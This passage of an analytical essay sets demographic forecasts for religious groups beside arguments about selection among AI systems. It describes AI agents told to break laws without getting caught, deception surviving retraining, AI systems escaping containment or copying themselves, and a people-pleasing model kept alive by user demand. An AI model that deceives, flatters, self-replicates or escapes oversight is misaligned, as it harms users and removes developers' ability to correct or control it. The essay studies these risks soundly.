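Kaufmann, Skirbekk and Goujon (2012), in *The end of secularization in Europe?*, replied that departures from religion slow down over time. They used surveys of ten west European countries between 1981 and 2008. In the countries that secularised early, including France, Britain and the Nordic states, weekly attendance was about the same for all generations born after 1945. In Spain, Ireland, Belgium and the Netherlands, which secularised later, it was still falling from one generation to the next. They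 compared churchgoers to customers facing a rising price, because those who value religion least leave first and the rest are less likely to follow. They thought immigration and the higher fertility of religious people might bring a "modest rebound" of religion in western Europe by mid-century.

The flattening is evidence that secularisation slows, but it happened when attendance was already very low. Kaufmann later estimated that only about 5% of people in France and Scandinavia attend services weekly. A birth advantage may eventually raise that figure, but after two centuries it has at best helped to stop the fall. A rebound that depends on immigration would also provide little evidence about selection within a society, because the new believers would have learned their religion elsewhere.

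### Choosing examples after the event

The Amish and the Haredim have larger families than these groups, so they can absorb far more departures than even the Mormons could. They also differ in that membership is a whole way of life, whereas Quiverfull families shared a conviction about children but had no common institution that could keep those children in the movement.

Insularity is a plausible explanation for why some fertile religious groups are still growing, but it was proposed after the outcome was known. Anyone who compares the groups still growing in 2026 will find some trait they share, whether or not it caused the growth. To test whether insularity is the cause, a researcher also has to count the insular groups whose birth rates fell, such as the Hutterites, and any that broke up so long ago that no one discusses them now.

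If 20 strict groups each had a 30% chance per generation of either ceasing to have large families or no longer keeping its children in the group, about seven would remain after three generations. A writer who studied only those seven would see only successes, but each would have just a 17% chance of lasting another five generations.

Researchers could run a fairer test by choosing the groups in advance. Juniewicz suggested thresholds for counting a group as exceptional. A group of 100,000 to a million people would need a fertility rate above four and at least double that of the surrounding society. A larger group would need a rate above three and at least 50% higher than the surrounding society's. Researchers could list every group that qualifies today and see how many still do in 2050.

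### Hanson's forecast

In the imaginary example, there is about a 72% chance that at least one of the seven groups lasts the extra five generations. Hanson's forecast requires only that some such group succeeds. The failures of the evangelicals and the Mormons therefore count less against his forecast than against Kaufmann's, which required broad religious populations to grow.

Hanson was cautious at first, noting that many young people leave fertile subcultures, so it was not obvious that these groups could keep growing. He later became more confident. *Cultural Rationality*, on Overcoming Bias, gives two reasons for expecting the Amish and the Haredim to win within a few centuries. First, they have grown quickly and stayed insular for over a century, through many large changes in the world around them. Second, nobody can repair the dominant culture. He argues that chief executives usually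 fail to stop their firms' cultures decaying, even though they have far more power over those cultures than any leader has over a society's.

The comparison with firms supports his case less than he suggests. If cultures tend to decay and leaders can rarely prevent it, the same could happen to Amish or Haredi culture. A century of evidence also covers only about four generations.

*Bow To Our Future Overlords*, a post on the same blog, sets out the rest of the argument. Hanson expects world population to fall soon, shrinking the economy and slowing innovation even more. Governments could pay people enough to have children, but voters would first have to want this. National cultures used to differ a good deal, but they were not insular enough to avoid converging on small families, so recovery would have to come from much more insular groups. The Amish refusal of modern technology would be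 less of a disadvantage in a world with little innovation. Hanson makes an exception for a future in which artificial general intelligence or an end to ageing arrives first.

He also advises admirers of the present culture to work out which of its achievements the Amish and similar groups might want, and to make those simple enough to adopt. He warns against forcing such groups to assimilate while they are small, because their birth rates might then fall too, which would raise the risk of human extinction.

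Critics doubt that a group can become large and remain closed. *I don't think the Amish are the future of America*, a post on the blog Jabberwocking, argues that "big and insular just isn't a stable combination" and compares Hanson's forecast to past panics about Catholics and Hispanics. The post attributes high fertility to keeping women at home and poorly educated. That explanation fits badly with Haredi women, most of whom have jobs. It also fits badly with Saudi Arabia, where birth rates fell for decades even though women needed a male guardian's permission to work or travel. The post then predicts that people who want children will gradually outnumber those who don't, so it accepts the principle of selection but not the groups Hanson expects it to favour.

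A reader of Hanson's post objected that hundreds of millions of Amish could not all live in small rural communities, so they would have to have fewer children or move to cities, where outside culture would reach them. The Haredim are a partial answer, since they live in dense cities and still have large families. The Amish have also moved into trades without losing more of their young people. But neither community has had to run a country. One commenter at Slate Star Codex pointed out that Amish teaching about church and state suits a permanent minority, and another that pacifists cannot control a government. If growth forced the Amish to give up pacifism, one of their central values would not have spread with their population.

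Hanson's historical precedent, that Christians outbred the rest of the Roman Empire, is also weaker than it looks. Stark, whom Kaufmann and colleagues cite, estimates that Christians grew by 40% a decade to about six million by the year 300. At that rate they doubled roughly every 20 years, as fast as the modern Amish. Because a large share of children then died young, no population could have grown that fast for centuries through births alone. Larger families and better survival may have helped, but most of the growth must have come from conversion, which the Amish barely attempt.

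### How long until a majority?

The Amish would have to double almost nine times to grow from 421,200 to about 170 million, half the present US population. The table shows how long that would take at different doubling times.

| Doubling time | Years to reach 170 million | Amish population in 2300 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | about 170 | 5.6 billion |
| 22 years | about 190 | 2.4 billion |
| 28 years | about 240 | 370 million |

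All three doubling times are close to rates that researchers have measured, but the totals they give for 2300 differ by a factor of 15. Jabberwocking mocks a news article that predicted 350 million Amish by 2300 if nothing changed. That figure fits a doubling time of about 28 years. The often-quoted 20 years would give more than half the world's present population. Slate Star Codex put an Amish majority about 400 years away "at a constant growth rate", which would require much slower growth than the Amish have ever had over a long period.

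A gradual change in family size has an even larger effect. If Amish women now have 6.2 children each, 85% of the children stay Amish, and the average family shrinks by half a child every generation, the Amish population would peak at about 52 million after eight generations (about 230 years) and then shrink, never coming near 170 million. This assumed decline in family size is slower than the Haredi decline since 2003.

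But those 52 million could still be almost half the country. If other Americans kept their present birth rate and nobody immigrated, they would number about 55 million by then, including former Amish and their descendants. There is no good reason to expect eight generations without immigration or any change in birth rates. The forecast of an Amish majority depends as much on those assumptions about everyone else as on what the Amish do.

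In *Kaufmann's Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?*, Collins had little confidence in most long-term projections of fertility and retention, but thought Kaufmann's scenario was worth considering even if it had only a 10% chance of happening. It is reasonable to treat Hanson's scenario the same way, as long as nobody takes the arithmetic as evidence of how likely it is.

One such forecast has already failed in Israel. Some Israelis once expected the high birth rate of the country's Muslim citizens to end its Jewish majority. In 1960 Muslim women had far more children than Jewish women, and projecting that gap forward would have led to that conclusion. Muslim fertility then fell steeply, while Jewish fertility held fairly steady and later rose a little. Jewish women now have more children on average than Muslim women.

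The forecasters were wrong about both Arab citizens and the Haredim. Most Arab citizens live in Arab towns and send their children to Arabic-language schools, yet this separation from the Jewish majority did not keep their families large. Few people in 1960 would have guessed that Haredi fertility would rise as much as it did, and the official projection for 2065 depends on a similar guess about Haredi births decades from now.

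## What the case suggests for selection among AI systems

Hanson's forecast for human cultures does not apply if artificial general intelligence arrives first. Other writers expect selection to operate in that future too, among the AI systems. If people copy, pay for and keep using some systems and drop others, the dispositions of the surviving systems become more common, whatever their designers intended. Such a disposition could be a tendency to bend rules, flatter users or give short answers. These dispositions count as values here only because they shape what a system does, whether or not the system cares about anything.

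### The argument that selection will favour selfish systems

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He reasons that competition between companies and between militaries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he and two co-authors call a trait selfish if it expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. By that definition, a system that helps engineers build more intelligent successors has behaved selfishly if humans find the successors harder to interpret, even if the engineers are pleased with them.

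Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which closely match the three conditions for selection on values. Systems differ, the differences affect how well they do, and later systems inherit those differences. In a story he uses as an illustration, some companies tell their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, never to break the law, while less responsible companies tell theirs not to get caught. The less restricted agents have more options, so they generally do better, and rivals copy the designs that do best. A careful developer can't prevent this by building well-behaved agents, because other developers will build less restricted ones that outcompete them.

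*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that affects whole institutions, arguing that people could lose influence over society's main systems as AI improves step by step, without hostile AI or any single breakthrough. Selection among institutions is one way this could happen. For example, a website that publishes whichever AI-written stories hold readers longest might outgrow one whose editors choose the stories, and over time editors would choose fewer of the stories people read. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Forecasts of an Amish majority similarly assume that birth rates and retention will stay high.

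### Breeding under human control

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), they point out that domestic animals meet the same conditions. Intense selection can produce gentle animals, as it does when a breeder keeps only the gentlest dogs.

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The most Darwinian cases involve small variations that offspring inherit from a few parents, with nobody guiding the process. AI engineers, by contrast, foresee some of the effects of their changes, replace whole designs at once and take ideas from other companies. Boudry and Friederich therefore doubt that even a fiercely competitive market would favour selfish systems if buyers wanted obedient ones.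 They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

Two biologists and an AI researcher drew a similar line in *Evolvable AI* (2026). Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. But they have less faith in breeders. Boudry quotes and answers three of their objections in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

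One objection to comparing AI development with animal breeding is that farmers select for traits such as milk or coat colour, which don't affect their control over the animal, while AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which might. Boudry answers that chess computers have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. That is weak reassurance about general-purpose agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, however well it plays.

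Müller and colleagues also argue that control is spread too widely for the comparison with breeding to hold, since anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the model file. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders produced the many kinds of dog, and that varied tastes make it less likely that one kind of AI will prevail. But varied tastes have this effect only if the people who shape AI systems want different things. If they all pay for computing power, they all have a reason to prefer cheaper systems, however many people there are.

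The third objection is that later users may undo what a developer selected for. A developer may want docile systems, while a social media platform favours whatever keeps people scrolling. Boudry accepts this but compares such systems to cigarettes, whose makers designed them to be addictive, and attributes the harm to human intentions. Those intentions may be to blame, but a disposition can spread just as far when a greedy company selects for it as when blind evolution does.

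In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. In a second essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders also worked without understanding genetics. But the scale is different. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. If customers then give its copies a million tasks a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day.

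Boudry also argues that deceptive behaviour harms a model's prospects, because AI companies retrain their models to remove it. But companies can remove only the deception they notice, so if some deceptive habits are harder to spot than others, retraining will leave the hardest to spot behind. Müller and colleagues make the same point about containment, which they compare to antibiotics. Unless containment works completely, it favours whatever can get round it.

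The two sides also disagree about how close an ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. One of Boudry's readers pointed to the recent incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A system that can escape is harder to breed selectively, although escaping is not the same as reproducing with inherited differences. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner.

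### Experiments with populations of language models

Researchers have begun to test these ideas on language models. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) placed groups of 20 agents in a simulated market for 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each round, all the agents got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

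Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rules or whether their answers were right, and the model that reworded the prompts had no information about the market.

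At first, the average agent had 37% accuracy and used about 310 tokens an answer, so it would lose a little over 200 units a round in either market and run out of money in the fifth round. For comparison, the experimenters also ran a version without payments, in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied random survivors. They ran each version ten times, with these average results.

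| Market | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Final agents descended from the leading founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 47% |
| Charge for output | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 93% |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for output, although the payment rules neither rewarded nor punished accuracy. The model calculates more reliably when it writes out its working, so agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.82. Prompts from the final rounds included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Inaccuracy spread because it accompanied short output, which the market rewarded, much as a community's views on dress can spread because they accompany large families.

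Accuracy also rose under random removal, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model may tend to add advice about careful work when it rewords a prompt. If so, inheritance in the second market favoured accuracy, but selection outweighed that effect.

Boudry could fairly call this breeding, since the experimenters wrote every rule. But nobody chose inaccurate agents, so the experimenters controlled the rules without controlling the result. The main limitation is that customers in the market that charged for output never checked an answer. Real buyers would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that the finding applies better to work that people can't or don't verify. They also used only one model and one kind of task, and their agents did not deal with one another.

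Selection among agents does not always favour bad behaviour. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents spent ten generations playing a game about giving to others. The top half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation grew among agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those that ran on GPT-4o, and did not reliably grow among those that ran on Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no control without selection, so a bias in how the models rewrote strategies could have caused some of the change.

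In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), Arend Hintze of Dalarna University studies reproduction by the models themselves. He notes that an agent can copy the file that holds its model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The copy is exact, so a lineage that reproduces only this way never varies and can't adapt.

To get variation, Hintze built tiny models that reproduce by writing out a program they have memorised. The program then trains a new model from scratch to do the same, and any mistakes in the text act as mutations. He began a population of 100 with a deliberately poor copier and gave every model the same computing budget. Only 5.5% of the original copier's offspring were exact copies, but after 16 generations the figure was 92%.

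An earlier population shows why having many offspring isn't enough. Hintze had chosen parents by how few resources they used to reproduce, without checking whether their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parental places. In the terms of the growth condition, it had very high fertility but no retention, because none of its offspring could reproduce. The population died out in the next generation.

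Content that did not affect reproduction decayed. Hintze gave one lineage 100 facts irrelevant to its success, and 26 of them had changed after 300 steps. In another experiment, the models copied their weights directly and altered them slightly each time. Twelve populations evolved a version of the program that no longer made the alterations. They then copied themselves perfectly and stopped adapting.

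Finally, he had Qwen3-0.6B, a small but real language model, train a successor on text it had generated. This took two to three days on a single graphics processor. The successor learned to reproduce the short program almost exactly, but on standard tests of knowledge and ability it recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing.

### Comparing AI systems with religious communities

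Hendrycks and his critics compare AI systems with wild and domestic species. Communities that pass on values through upbringing offer another comparison. The table shows which parts of this comparison are based on published work about AI and which are inference.

| In a religious community | Among AI systems | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Births | Copies of a model, or successor models | Hintze on forms of copying; the parallel is inference |
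| Retention | Dispositions that survive copying, retraining and succession | Inference |
| Assimilation | Training on shared data and imitation of rivals | Boudry and Friederich on shared improvements; the rest is inference |
| Land and subsidy | Computing power and paying users | Inference |
| A generation of 25 to 30 years | A generation of minutes to months | Hendrycks |

The counterpart of a birth could be either a new copy of an AI model or a successor to it, and these differ far more than two children in a family do. A popular model may run as thousands of identical copies, all of which can disappear when its developer withdraws it. A successor is a new model, often with different training data and a different design. The number of copies in use is therefore weak evidence of whether the next model will have the same dispositions.

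**Retention.** An exact copy of a model has the same weights as the original, but it doesn't always behave the same way. All of Pilgrim and colleagues' agents ran on the same model, yet by the end they were right 94% of the time in one market and 10% in the other because their instructions differed. Retraining can lose much more than copying does. Hintze's successor model kept only part of its parent's knowledge, and he did not test whether anything like values survived. Neither experiment provides a retention rate comparable to the 85% of children who stay Amish or Haredi.

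**Assimilation.** Boudry and Friederich point out that developers copy improvements from one another, which mixes lines of descent and weakens natural selection. Models that learn from the same web pages, or from one another's output, may also grow alike whatever their predecessors were. A company can insulate itself by keeping its methods secret, but it has good reason to copy a rival's popular feature. Imitation could therefore erase a disposition or spread it to every major system within a year.

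**Land and subsidy.** Somebody has to pay for a model's computing power, which makes AI systems more dependent on the host society than the Amish, who buy their own land. Unlike the Haredim, AI systems cannot vote to defend their funding, though their users can cancel subscriptions and protest. According to the argument from scale, a growing community strains its host society, but growth may make AI systems more secure. If they take over more of the host society's work, as Hendrycks expects, people will depend more on them and find it harder to switch them off.

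Hendrycks stresses that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years, and he imagines several AI generations passing within minutes. One of Hintze's lineages of tiny models went through 107 generations in an hour and a quarter, which would take humans almost 3,000 years. Commercial models change more slowly. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and retired the model's main versions from ChatGPT the following February (OpenAI, 2026). Even at two generations a year, eight generations would take four years, compared with more than two centuries for humans. But short generations also give developers more chances to correct mistakes, and developers, unlike parents, can withdraw a generation.

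### What exact copying does to the growth condition

The growth condition for communities also applies to AI systems if we replace daughters with successor systems, and the retention rate with the share of successors that keep a given disposition. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Successors per system or woman | Share that keep the value | Net growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
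| Community that relies on upbringing | 1.1 | 85% | 0.94 |
| AI systems that people copy almost exactly | 1.1 | 99.9% | 1.10 |
| AI systems that train their own successors | 1.1 | 35% | 0.39 |
| AI systems whose developer rejects the value | 0 | 99.9% | 0 |

With such a small advantage in births, the community would shrink, but the same advantage would make AI systems with the value grow in number, because the value is copied almost exactly. If a generation lasted one month, their number would double in a little over seven months.

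The effect on their share of the population is even larger. Suppose other systems each leave exactly one successor and none of them acquires the value. By the formula for a community's final share, the favoured type would settle at about 99% of all systems if 99.9% of its successors kept the value, but its share would fall towards zero if only 85% did. At the 99.9% rate, it would grow from 1% to half the population in about 49 generations, which is four years with monthly generations and 1,300 years with human ones.

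AI systems that are copied exactly would not face the main limit on the growth of religious communities. Evangelicals and Mormons lost ground partly because many children left, and the Hutterites' growth slowed because those who stayed had smaller families. An exact copy has the same weights as the original, so copying alone can't cause either kind of change.

Selection on values can happen among AI systems even if, as Hintze concludes, exact copies can't evolve. A single lineage of perfect copies never produces anything new, but when several different models are in use, people can copy one more than the others, and selection on values needs only that difference. Developers also add new variation each time they train a model.

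All this assumes that a system's success determines how many successors it has. A developer who chooses every successor can break that link. If the developer refuses to copy or build on any system with a particular disposition, that disposition's net growth factor is 0 × 0.999 = 0, however fast the systems could otherwise multiply. No bishop or rabbi has comparable power over births. This control is the best argument for Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding.

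But the developer first has to recognise the disposition. If each system that has it would otherwise leave three successors, the developer must catch and reject more than two thirds of them to keep the growth factor below 1. If each would leave 100, it must catch more than 99%. These figures assume a separate decision about each successor. In practice a developer may train a single successor for all its customers, so one decision would determine whether every copy has the disposition.

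The developer also has to control every copy. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, reports that he and his co-authors want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". That would rule out open-weight models in their present form, because a developer can't take back a file that other people have downloaded. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need something measurable before they can apply the distinction between breeding and an open ecosystem. One candidate would be the growth factor of copies outside the developer's control.

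### The protests over GPT-4o

Users have already kept one model in service for longer than its developer planned. Some people grew attached to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model with a people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI removed the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. So many paying customers objected that OpenAI restored it within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI later said that some subscribers wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

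On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. A users' campaign accused the company of a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported plans for demonstrations at OpenAI's offices. This time the company did not give way, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure may understate the demand. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so if the figure counts all users, the share among those who could choose GPT-4o was higher.

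The first part of this story fits Hendrycks's argument, because a disposition that some users liked helped keep a system in service for another six months, against its developer's original plan. It also counts somewhat against Boudry, who argues that language models have no stake in deceiving anyone because their spread doesn't depend on it. Boudry may be right about deception, but GPT-4o's extra months depended partly on how it talked to people. Boudry could reply that its users kept it much as people keep poodles for their fluffiness. Nothing in the episode suggests that GPT-4o acted to save itself, but selection can favour a system that doesn't.

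The second part fits Boudry and Friederich's view better. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT despite an organised campaign to keep it. The protesters were customers, and the company could afford to lose some of them, whereas Haredi voters have at times held the balance of power in a divided parliament.

GPT-4o's style may have survived in later models after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. OpenAI said that feedback about GPT-4o "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2", including their personality, according to ITPro. If so, OpenAI passed on part of what users had liked without copying the model, much as people who leave a religious community may keep a taste for large families. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include a measure of how similar the models were. GPT-5.1 was also soon removed from ChatGPT, by 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT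 models*.

Some users tried to preserve GPT-4o by building their own versions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described their efforts in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, shortly before the model was due to be removed from ChatGPT. OpenAI still offered GPT-4o to software developers, so a home-made version could run on the original model for as long as the company allowed. A version that imitated GPT-4o's style on an open-weight model would copy its personality less faithfully, but OpenAI could not withdraw it.
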